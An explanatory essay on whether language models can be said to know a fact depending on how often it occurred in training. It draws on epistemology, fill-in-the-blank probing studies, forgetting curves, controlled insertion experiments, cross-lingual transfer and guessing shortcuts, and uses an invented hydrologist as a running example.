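# Whether a language model knows a fact it met never, once, ten times or thousands of times in training

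## What it would mean for a language model to know a fact

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them for facts, such as where someone was born, who founded a company, or when a treaty took effect. Some of those facts appear many thousands of times in the training text, some only once, and some not at all. Experiments can test how much the number of appearances matters, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model "knows" a fact, however often it appeared.

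An invented case makes both questions easier to handle. Orsolya Fenwick is a hydrologist born in Szeged, a city in southern Hungary. A laboratory trains four models that have the same design and differ only in how many passages of their training text give Fenwick's birthplace. Model 0 has no such passages, Model 1 has one, Model 10 has ten and Model 1,000 has a thousand. If someone asks each model where Fenwick was born, which of them know the answer?

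Model 0 might well output "Szeged" without having met the fact, since Orsolya is a Hungarian name and Szeged is one of Hungary's larger cities, and Model 1 might output "Budapest" even though it met the fact once. This complicates the answer that Model 1,000 knows the fact, Model 0 does not, and the other two lie somewhere between.

An occurrence of a fact is one passage of training text that states it in any wording, such as "Fenwick, a native of Szeged". If three hundred websites reprint a newspaper profile that gives her birthplace, each copy counts as an occurrence. A passage about her work on river sediment doesn't count if it leaves out her birthplace. Model 1,000 may therefore have been trained on a thousand different sentences stating the fact, or on the same sentence a thousand times.

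### From training text to an answer

A language model contains a network of simple computing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training sets the weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, in a stage called pretraining. Further training on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked then turns the model into a usable chatbot.

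When a model trains on the passage "Fenwick was born in Szeged", it might give "Szeged" a probability of one in fifty thousand after "in". The error, usually measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, is then large. The training algorithm works out which direction of change in each weight would have raised the probability, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Later passages about football and tax law move the same weights again. Model 0 never receives the adjustment towards Szeged, Model 1 receives it once, and Model 1,000 receives it a thousand times, in among the adjustments from everything else. Training creates no separate entry for Fenwick, so whatever remains of the passage is in changes to weights that the model also uses for every other prediction.

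To answer a question, the finished model runs the same computation with the weights held fixed. It gives each token $v$ a score $z_v$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

When a name takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

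*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT-large, a model with 340 million weights that fills in blanks in sentences instead of continuing them. One test sentence was "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", where the right answer is Florence. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, which is about 17% each, and gave Naples 15%. For the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died, it gave Paris 61% and the runner-up, London, 3%.

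A developer can have a model always output the most probable token, so that the same question always gets the same answer. Chatbots commonly draw each token at random instead, in proportion to its probability. With the figures for Conti, a model would then answer Florence about one time in six and Rome just as often, though its weights don't change between tries. A setting called temperature also changes the odds, by dividing every score before the softmax step. For Adam, the odds of Paris over London are 20 to 1 at a temperature of 1, about 400 to 1 at 0.5, and less than 5 to 1 at 2.

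So the share of tries on which a model gets a fact right depends partly on a setting that the user can change. Millière and Buckner report this as one of several objections by the philosophers Keeling and Street to the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence. Another is that the probability of a string of tokens is not the same as confidence in a proposition. In Fenwick's case, a model might divide its probability between "Szeged" and "southern Hungary", and a low figure for "Szeged" would then be a poor measure of how firmly the weights tie her to the place.

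A model can also answer correctly while relying very little on Fenwick's traces in its weights. If the user pastes her biography into the question, or the chatbot runs a web search and adds the results to its input, Model 0 can do as well as Model 1,000. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) tested models on the same fill-in-the-blank questions with and without an accompanying passage. Relevant passages raised BERT's scores significantly, according to the summary in *How to Query Language Models?* (2021). A model that relies on the passage can't give the answer once the passage is removed. The number of times a fact occurs in training matters for what the model can produce from its weights alone. Here, "recall" means producing the fact that way in answer to a question, with no search tool or source text.

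### The traditional analysis and Gettier's objection

Philosophers usually start from a three-part definition of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives as follows: a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Nobody can know that Fenwick was born in Vienna if she was born somewhere else. Believing something here means having settled the question, which is more than leaning one way. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but didn't know. A person can be justified in this sense without having argued for the belief, or even being able to. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would be at a loss to defend the claim.

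The three conditions turned out not to be enough. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, unknown to him, he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because what makes it true has nothing to do with his evidence. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the definition, and none has won wide acceptance.

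So there is no agreed definition of knowledge to judge the four models by. The kind of luck Gettier described could also occur in training text. Suppose the writer of the only passage in Model 1's training text that states the fact had confused Fenwick with a colleague who also comes from Szeged. The passage would be true only by coincidence, and Model 1 might answer correctly because of it.

### Three questions in one

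"Which of the four models knows?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether "knows" applies to such systems at all. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that language models have no beliefs or intentional states, only "knowledge-like functional states", meaning that they produce text that tracks their training data and that people treat as informative. If that is right and knowing requires believing, none of the four models knows where Fenwick was born, however often the fact appeared in training. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, argue that chatbots do have beliefs. People reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, they recognise it just as readily in a chatbot, and answering requires beliefs. The first step is the weak point, since a sceptic will reply that what the chatbot does only looks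 like answering.

Millière and Buckner refute one argument for the sceptical side, that models can have no capacity beyond predicting tokens because developers train them to predict tokens. A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does, and the argument also overlooks the training that comes after pretraining. Refuting it does not show that models know anything, however. When Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked whether current models know anything, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes, while 31% of the computer scientists answered no and 34% yes.

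Someone who accepts the word "know", or uses it only as shorthand, still has to decide which facts it covers. The number of times a fact occurred in training matters to that decision, but "Szeged" from Model 0 and "Szeged" from Model 1,000 are the same output. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is supposed to reveal. A model can answer correctly because of a shallow cue in the question, or incorrectly because of awkward wording unrelated to the fact.

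Suppose Model 10 outputs "Szeged" on seven tries out of ten, or reliably for one wording of the question and never for another. The traditional definition of knowledge has the form "if and only if", which leaves no obvious room for degrees of knowledge. One could reply that Model 10 partly knows the fact, that it knows the fact only if it passes some threshold, or that the probabilities measure something other than knowledge. Even those who refuse to speak of knowledge here face a version of this choice, since they will want to say whether Model 10 can recall the birthplace.

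When a model fails on a reworded question, the failure by itself is evidence only about whether that model knows that fact. Critics often cite such failures as a sign that language models know nothing, but that conclusion needs a further argument, for instance that the model would also fail on reworded versions of every other question it gets right.

### A correctly filled blank

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues gave machine learning researchers a definition of knowing a fact that they could measure. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing word in a sentence that expresses the fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". They took facts from existing databases, wrote one sentence template by hand for each type of fact, blanked out the answer, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. The strictest score counted only the facts for which the right word came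 first. Conti's birthplace is a miss on that score because the model ranked Rome ahead of Florence, though by a margin too small to show in the printed figures.

BERT-large, the best of the six models, got 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata right. A rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact would have scored 22%. For one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the rule under 2%, so the model had learned something about individual countries. For birthplaces in a second collection, BERT-large scored 16.1% and the rule 4.6%.

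Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different template might have got an answer that theirs missed. *How to Query Language Models?* later supported this, reporting that a more varied set of prompts significantly improved BERT's results. But the scores are a lower bound only if the model knows every fact it fills in correctly, which is doubtful. Petroni and colleagues conceded that BERT-large might be right only because it had learned which names tend to appear near which places.

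*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested this by negating the sentences or putting a misleading word, such as "Talk?", in front of them. A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), reports that such changes sharply reduced accuracy, and cites evidence that BERT could guess answers from surface cues in the wording. The 2019 score can therefore be too low, because better questions would have brought out more facts, or too high, because it includes correct guesses.

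The definition is close to a weak, "lightweight" sense of "know" that some epistemologists accept, which requires only true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this sense with a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. One might think the answer is just the number who write "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Counting the blanks a model fills in correctly is similar, except that with students we take the belief for granted. Most philosophers who allow the weak sense say there is also a stronger one, and that the theory of knowledge is about the stronger one.

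Later researchers required a model to do more than fill in one blank correctly. Fierro and colleagues set out five philosophical definitions of knowledge and what each would require of a model. They also note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg. Some researchers therefore require the right answer across paraphrases. Others also test facts that follow from the first, such as whether a model that gives Inter Miami as Lionel Messi's club also gives Miami as the city where he lives.

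Both requirements rule out answers that depend on one particular wording, but they don't rule out Model 0's lucky guess. If Model 0 guesses "Szeged" from the sound of Fenwick's first name, it may give the same answer to any number of paraphrases, and it will also give "Hungary" as her country of birth. Reversing the question is a harder test, because nothing would lead Model 0 to Fenwick if it were asked to name a hydrologist born in Szeged. Recall that succeeds across wordings and in both directions can be called robust recall, and it is a much stricter standard than the 2019 definition.

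## How the number of occurrences affects what a model can recall

Each passage that gives Fenwick's birthplace makes "Szeged" a more probable answer, but training on other text then undoes part of the gain. What remains of the gain from Model 10's ten passages at the end of pretraining may or may not be enough for it to answer "Szeged". How much remains depends on the size of the model, how much other text it trains on, and when the ten passages appear during training.

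### Gains that fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns new facts from one training step to the next. They resumed pretraining partly trained copies of OLMo, a language model whose training data is public, and added 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the usual text. In one version each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, and in another it appeared once. After each step the researchers measured the log probability the model gave to a missing phrase in test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements.

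The log probability rose sharply after each insertion, peaked some steps later and then declined. The peak comes late because the training algorithm carries part of each adjustment over into later steps. Despite the declines, the gains built up over the ten insertions. Sentences copied from the passage gained most, and those that combined several statements gained least. The version of OLMo with 7 billion weights gained more from each occurrence than the version with 1 billion. Copies that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an occurrence than copies that had trained on 170 billion.

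To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues defined $R(t)$ as the share of the gain that is left $t$ steps after the last peak, and fitted

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ measures the speed of forgetting. For the larger model it came out between 0.14 and 0.26. The loss depends on the ratio of the two times, so the model forgets as much between step 10 and step 100 as it does between step 100 and step 1,000. Exact repeats of a passage generally faded faster than reworded versions.

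An invented calculation shows how gains of this kind can turn into recall. Suppose that before training on the fact, a model gives "Budapest" a score 9 points higher than "Szeged", using the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Each occurrence closes the gap by 1 point, and a fraction $r$ of everything gained so far survives until the next occurrence. Just after occurrence number $n$, the total gain is

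$$G_n = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If half the gain remains after each gap, the total never reaches 2 points, and "Budapest" stays more probable even after a thousand occurrences. If 95% remains, the total approaches 20 points and passes 9 at the twelfth occurrence. Model 10 would then stop at about 8 points, with "Budapest" still 2.7 times as probable as "Szeged". It would be wrong every time if it always output the most probable name, and right on about 27% of tries if it drew names at random in proportion to their probability and these two cities were the only possible answers.

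Real forgetting slows down with time instead of removing a fixed share, and Chang and colleagues found that the first occurrence had a larger effect than later ones. The calculation still shows why the surviving fraction can matter more than the number of occurrences.

### A limit on the gap between occurrences

How much of the gain in a fact's probability survives depends on how much other text comes between occurrences. Chang and colleagues extended their fitted lines to the point where none of the gain would be left, and argued for a "learnability threshold". If a fact recurs at intervals longer than this threshold, each gain disappears before the next, and the model will never learn the fact however long training goes on. If the fact recurs more often, the gains add up until the model outputs it.

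This threshold could explain why models do badly on obscure facts. Larger and more varied training sets would then help because more facts recur often enough to be retained, not because the model learns each one faster. The threshold also depends on training settings. Cutting the number of text sequences in each training step from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated interval at which everything was lost dozens of times shorter.

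The threshold was a hypothesis in 2024, and the evidence for it was indirect because it came from extending a fitted line well beyond the measurements. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that the real threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies with the type of fact and the number of related facts in the training text. They also measured only probabilities and never asked the models to produce answers, so their results don't show how many times a fact must occur before a model outputs it.

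### Counting occurrences in real text

Counting how often a real fact appears in the training text is hard when the text runs to billions or trillions of words, so early studies used approximations. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that models did poorly where there were few. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views instead and found that models recalled facts better when the subject's page had more views.

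Page views are easy to get, but they measure what people read rather than what a model trained on. They also give every fact about a subject the same count. If a dam failure put Fenwick in the news, thousands of people might look her up while the number of passages giving her birthplace stayed at one.

Counting documents gives a closer estimate of how often a model met a fact, but the count can be too low or too high. A search for "Orsolya Fenwick" misses a passage that calls her "the Szeged-born hydrologist", while a search for "Fenwick" also returns documents about other people with that surname. A document that names both her and Szeged may be about a lecture she gave there rather than her birth.

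*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, using its hyperlinks and software that works out what a name or pronoun refers to. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, and they also catch mentions such as "the team". The paper compares this method with ordinary text searches on 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge the results. More than 97% of the passages the method returned concerned the entity, compared with 84% for a search for the exact name and as low as 27% for a looser search that accepted nicknames and ignored capitalization.

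Researchers trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion weights on labelled text to compare each model's answers with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. This count tracked accuracy better than page views or the number of passages mentioning the subject alone or the answer alone. The same was true of models that other developers had trained on different text.

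On PopQA, which consists mostly of questions about obscure facts, the LMEnt models answered 7.4% correctly. They answered 66% correctly when the question's subject and answer often appeared together in the training data. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on roughly a thousand times as much data, scored 13.9% overall and 74% on those more common facts. Its advantage on common facts was fairly small, and Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the overall difference to rare ones. Making the LMEnt models larger helped with facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but had little effect on facts with between 1 and 100 such passages.

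The model sometimes began to recall facts with few shared passages and stopped recalling facts with many. Gottesman and colleagues tested the 1-billion-weight model every 20,000 steps and counted the shared passages in each interval. The model's answers went from wrong to right for 8% of facts with 1 to 10 shared passages, and from right to wrong for 5.2% of facts with more than 1,000. How the passages referred to the two entities may partly explain this. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a higher proportion of passages that named both entities, instead of using "he" or a description.

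The count of passages that mention both entities can overstate how often a model met the fact, because some of those passages may not state it. The count can also be too low, because some of the models were trained on the whole of Wikipedia six times. Those models would have met a single Wikipedia passage giving Fenwick's birthplace six times.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the number of occurrences, because common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. A famous person's birthplace may be easier to guess, and the training text will contain many related facts that point towards it. To isolate the effect, researchers have to control how many times each fact appears in training.

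### Inserting the same text a known number of times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in a model's training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They removed 7,540 documents from the ordinary training text because these overlapped with the texts they planned to insert. The inserted material made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

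Some of the inserted texts were biographies of invented people, such as Dora Sloan, born in Phoenix, Arizona. Each biography followed the same template and gave details including a nationality, a university and an email address. When the prompt supplied most of a biography, 16 copies in the training data were enough for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens to give the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

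How many occurrences a model needs to recall a fact therefore depends on the test. A user who asks where Orsolya Fenwick was born supplies little besides her name, which resembles the harder test. After training on 16 copies of her biography, a model may be able to complete the text almost perfectly and still fail to answer that question.

Results also varied between details in the same biography. Email addresses were comparatively easy to recover. Each person had a long random identification code, which the models could often complete from the preceding text but could not produce from the name alone. Every detail in a biography occurred the same number of times, so the count can't explain these differences.

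Weaker traces show up in a different test, which checks whether a model gives a biography it trained on a higher probability than biographies it never saw. A score of 0.5 means that the two groups can't be told apart, and a score of 1 means that they separate perfectly. For the 1-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues report these scores:

| Copies in training | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
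|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores measure whether training on a text left a detectable trace, and a model can have that trace without being able to answer a question about the text. In this fairly small model, one copy left almost no trace that the test could detect. Ten copies of a biography would give a score between 0.56 and 0.70, which is a weak trace.

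The choice of measure affects where learning seems to begin. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens gave Wikipedia passages detectably higher probabilities after 4 copies, but began to reproduce them word for word only after 16. Wei and colleagues also inserted PopQA questions with their answers, and a single copy raised accuracy. But that inserted text had the same form as the test, and few facts on the web appear in that form.

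Wei and colleagues also tested how the amount of other training text affects what a model remembers. Sixteen copies appear about once every 6 billion tokens in a training set of 100 billion tokens, and about once every 31 billion in a set of 500 billion. With the same number of copies, the model trained on the larger set remembered less on nearly all the tests. A larger model partly makes up for this, since the model with 8 billion weights remembered more than the one with 1 billion at every number of copies.

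Timing also had a large effect. The researchers trained additional 1-billion-weight models in which the inserted texts appeared during only one quarter of training. When the texts appeared in the first quarter, the finished model did not recall them. When they appeared in the last quarter, it recalled more than a model trained on the same texts spread throughout training. Recall of the texts copied 256 times rose while the copies were appearing and declined once they stopped.

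Chang and colleagues had also seen gains fade when nothing renewed them, over a much shorter stretch of training. The result partly supports their view that spacing matters, although Wei and colleagues did not look for an interval between occurrences beyond which gains no longer accumulate. For Fenwick, ten passages near the end of training could therefore improve recall more than a larger number near the beginning.

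### From zero to a thousand occurrences

Repeating a fact in exact copies is somewhat artificial, since people writing about Fenwick would mostly use their own words. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*) therefore added short texts to the training data that stated the same fact in different ways. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks, and had another language model write 200 to 300 texts about each fact in each language. The texts averaged about 20 tokens and imitated formats such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. After training, the researchers tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions.

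In models with 360 million weights that trained on English, accuracy was 34% for facts with no occurrences, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 96%. It climbed steeply over roughly the first 300 occurrences and levelled off at around 1,000. In a second set of invented facts, about people with common names, accuracy started at 60% and levelled off at about 87%. Gaber and colleagues suspect that real people with the same names, or faults in the generated questions, affected those results. Because the models scored 60% with no occurrences, that score on a test of this kind isn't evidence that a model has learned anything.

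Ten occurrences fall near the bottom of the steep part of the curve. Gaber and colleagues describe the curve as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the count adds about the same amount of accuracy. If it were exactly logarithmic between 34% at zero and 96% at 1,000, accuracy at ten occurrences would be about 56%. That figure is an interpolation, not a measurement. Multiple choice is also easier than recall, because the model only has to pick the right answer from four options.

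Gaber and colleagues note that their curve agrees with earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on artificial data and found near-perfect memorisation after 1,000 exposures to each fact. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li also measured, in bits, how much factual information a model can hold in total. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one birthplace from 1,024 equally likely towns takes ten bits. Models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100.

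A model trained on each fact 100 times can store roughly half as much as one trained on each fact 1,000 times. This limit applies to the whole collection of facts, and we can infer little from it about any single one. A model with plenty of spare capacity could easily learn Fenwick's birthplace from 100 occurrences. All the facts share the same limited set of weights, and repeating them more often lets more of them fit.

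Models learned much faster in both sets of experiments than Kandpal and colleagues had found with real training text. Gaber and colleagues suggest that the older counts may have been too high because they included documents that mentioned the subject without stating the fact. If so, a real fact with a thousand relevant documents may have occurred far fewer than a thousand times.

### Occurrences in another language

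A count can also mislead when the passages are in a different language from the question. Gaber and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test this. They trained models on two languages, inserted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of them, and then fitted a straight line to the accuracy on questions in language $A$:

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of occurrences in the two languages, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the average gains from one occurrence in each. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the average gain from an occurrence in the foreign language relative to one in the native language.

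For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% in the 360-million-weight model. On this estimate, 1,000 occurrences in Arabic help with an English question about as much as nine occurrences in English. In a 7-billion-weight model the ratio was 5.9%, so 1,000 occurrences in another language help about as much as 59 in the language of the question.

The figure of nine comes from a straight-line fit, which spreads the gain evenly over the whole range up to 1,000 occurrences, even though each occurrence counts for a lot at the start of the learning curve. In one typical run, each native occurrence added 0.049 percentage points under this fit, so nine would add less than half a point. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curved formula, which fits the data better and gives lower ratios of 0.15% and 0.09%. Under that formula, the thousand foreign occurrences are worth between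 one and two native ones in the smaller model and about one in the larger.

The researchers prefer the straight line because the curved formula doesn't isolate the effect of the foreign occurrences as cleanly. The larger model shares more between languages than the smaller one according to the straight line, but slightly less according to the curve. Very little carries over by either method.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers made a second copy of English by giving every token a new identification number, so the two copies had the same words and grammar but shared no tokens. Facts inserted in one copy still did not measurably help the model answer questions in the other. When the researchers tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart, an occurrence in the other copy helped 82.7% as much as one in the same copy.

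If most of Model 1,000's passages about Fenwick were in Hungarian, it might do little better on an English question than a model with a handful of English passages. The effect would probably be less extreme than the Arabic figures suggest, because "Szeged" is spelled the same way in English and Hungarian. Gaber and colleagues wrote the names of their invented entities in each language's own script, so not even the names shared tokens between English and Arabic.

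### Whether recall begins at a particular count

The number of occurrences needed for near-perfect recall differs widely between experiments, and neither number below would hold if the researchers had swapped tests. In Wei and colleagues' study, accuracy was close to 100% after 16 copies, while in Gaber and colleagues' it took around 1,000 occurrences to reach 96%. Wei and colleagues used a model more than twenty times the size, and their prompts repeated most of a memorised text. Gaber and colleagues used questions that were not in the training data, about facts that appeared there in many different wordings.

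Each fact could still have its own tipping point in a given model, even though Gaber and colleagues' curve is smooth. The curve averages over many facts, so it would rise smoothly even if each fact went abruptly from unknown to known at a different count. In the invented calculation about Budapest and Szeged, the gap between the two scores closes gradually, but the most probable answer changes abruptly at the twelfth occurrence.

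Two findings suggest that a fact does not cross a tipping point permanently. Chang and colleagues saw the underlying probability rise and fall with each occurrence, so a fact near the threshold could cross it several times. Gottesman and colleagues tested the same questions at six stages of training and found that some answers switched between right and wrong. The model's top answer can change suddenly, but the underlying probabilities change gradually and can reverse.

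No single number of occurrences marks the start of recall across models, and even within one model the number means little without knowing how recall was tested. The choice of test matters most at ten occurrences, when a model might complete a familiar passage about Fenwick but fail when asked directly where she was born. After a thousand occurrences, spread over training and in the language of the question, the models in these experiments did well on most tests.

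These numbers are hard to apply to commercial models. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the model that needed 16 copies. Sixteen copies spread through that much text would appear about once every trillion tokens. A much larger model also gains more from each occurrence, but none of these experiments shows whether that would make up for the wider spacing.

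## Correct answers about facts that never appeared in training

A model can correctly answer a question about a fact that never appeared in its training text. It may get the answer right by chance, guess it from a name or from how common each possible answer is, apply a general rule, or infer it from other facts in the text. Applying a rule or making an inference looks much more like knowledge than guessing does.

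### How often a guess is right

A model that picks at random among four options is right one time in four. A random guess at the day and month of someone's birthday is right about one time in 365. Nationality is far easier to guess because a surname often points to one country, so a guess from the surname might be right, say, half the time.

These rates change what a correct answer proves. Imagine a model that has retained one in ten of the facts on a test, always gets those right, and guesses the rest with success rate $g$. The share of its correct answers that come from retained facts is

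$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9g}$$

One correct answer raises the probability that the model retained the fact from 10% to 98% for a birthday, 31% for a four-option question and 18% for a nationality.

Repeating a question helps detect some kinds of guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has less than a 3% chance of answering correctly on more than half of eight tries. But a model that guesses from a name may give the same answer all eight times, which repetition would not detect as guessing.

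Suppose Model 0 infers from "Orsolya" that Fenwick is Hungarian and has no other evidence about where Fenwick was born. Szeged has about 160,000 of Hungary's 9.6 million people, so if the model sampled cities in proportion to their population, it would answer "Szeged" about one time in sixty. If it always chose the most probable city, it would answer "Budapest" every time. That answer would be wrong for Fenwick but right for a Hungarian born in Budapest, though the model had retained nothing about either person.

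Researchers can correct a test score for guessing. If a model scores $a$ overall and guesses correctly at rate $g$, the share of facts it has actually retained is

$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

assuming that it always gets retained facts right. Take Gaber and colleagues' four-option questions about invented people, where accuracy rose from 60% with no occurrences to about 87%. Using the nominal guessing rate of 25% gives a retained share of 83%, but using the 60% gives 67.5%. The second figure is the better estimate, since the models evidently had some way of beating blind chance. In Fenwick's case, Model 0's score is the baseline for judging Model 10.

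### Names that give the answer away

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) argued in *E-BERT* that many of the answers on Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test could be guessed from names. They describe a quiz player who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, then gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor. The second answer suggests that the player guessed the first one from the name. The smaller version of BERT gave the same two answers, as well as Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis, both French-speaking actors.

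To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues deleted questions whose subject's name might reveal the answer. They first removed questions where the name contained the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people, they then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the person's name was common in, and deleted the question if the right answer was among its top three answers. This second filter removed 56% of the nationality questions. BERT's average score fell from 29.2% on the full test to 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both.

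BERT's score seems to have dropped mostly because the spelling of the names no longer helped it, rather than because the remaining questions were harder. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that couldn't use the spelling, because a list of numbers computed from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name. That version scored 29.1% on the full test and 28.2% on the reduced one, so the remaining questions were hardly any harder for it.

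BERT may well have retained Marais's native language from its training text, and we can't tell from a correct answer whether it did. The filter therefore doesn't show that BERT guessed the answer to every question it deleted. The 56% figure also isn't the success rate of guessing from a surname, because the filter deleted a question if the right country was anywhere in the top three for either name.

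Later models had the same weakness. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six models built to hold more facts, and all six scored lower on the reduced test. On the Wikidata questions, one model's score fell from 32.0% to 22.9%.

A similar check for Fenwick would be to ask Model 10 about an invented Orsolya with a different surname. If it answers "Szeged" for her too, it is probably inferring the answer from the first name.

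### Picking the more common name

When a question compares two things, a model can take a different shortcut and pick the name that appears more often in its training text. France has about 212 million mentions in the training text of OLMo-2 and Brazil has 67 million, so a model using this shortcut would answer that France is larger, although Brazil is about fifteen times as large.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined when models rely on this shortcut. At each saved stage of training, they tried to predict a model's choices from how often each name had appeared so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. They left out each factor in turn to see which mattered most to the prediction.

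During training, small models with 163 million weights first answered comparison questions by picking the more frequent name, then by picking the name in a particular position in the question, and finally by picking the correct one. They reached the last stage when correct comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, but not at 0.01%. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often the names appeared, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker, so the training text was causing it.

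OLMo-2 models, trained on ordinary text, went through the phases in largely the same order. At the earliest public stage of the 32-billion-weight version, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 variants of the task. This included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, which is evidence against the model already having a rough grasp of the sizes. When asked which country is larger, the 13-billion and 32-billion-weight versions eventually chose by true area, but the 1-billion and 7-billion-weight versions never did.

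Countries that are mentioned more often tend to be larger, so a model can beat the 50% chance rate on questions about which of two countries is larger by picking the one mentioned more often, without remembering any country's area. A fair test needs pairs in which the less frequently mentioned country is the larger one.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten fully trained models on pairs of rivers, buildings, cities and other things. Most such pairs are not compared anywhere on the web, so the correct comparison never appeared in training, though the two numbers, such as the rivers' lengths, usually did. The researchers asked each model for the two numbers separately and also to compare the pair. The models would have been right more often if their comparisons had followed the numbers they gave.

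Lehmann and colleagues then balanced the questions so that each shortcut pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. The order of the two names had the largest effect. The smallest Qwen3 model was about twice as likely to be right when the correct item was in the position the model tended to choose. The largest models were about 1.5 times as likely to compare two items correctly when their own numbers for those items were in the right order. All the models relied more on their own numbers when they could write out their reasoning first.

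So a model can have both facts needed to answer a question and still use a shortcut instead. When the shortcut happens to lead to the right answer, that answer doesn't show whether the model used the facts.

### Rules and scattered evidence

The sum 48,391 + 27,566 = 75,957 probably appears nowhere in most models' training text. Two five-digit numbers can add up to any of about 180,000 totals, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be a blind guess. The model must have a method that works for numbers that never appeared together in training, though not necessarily the one taught in schools. It might combine one rule for the last digit with another for the approximate size of the total.

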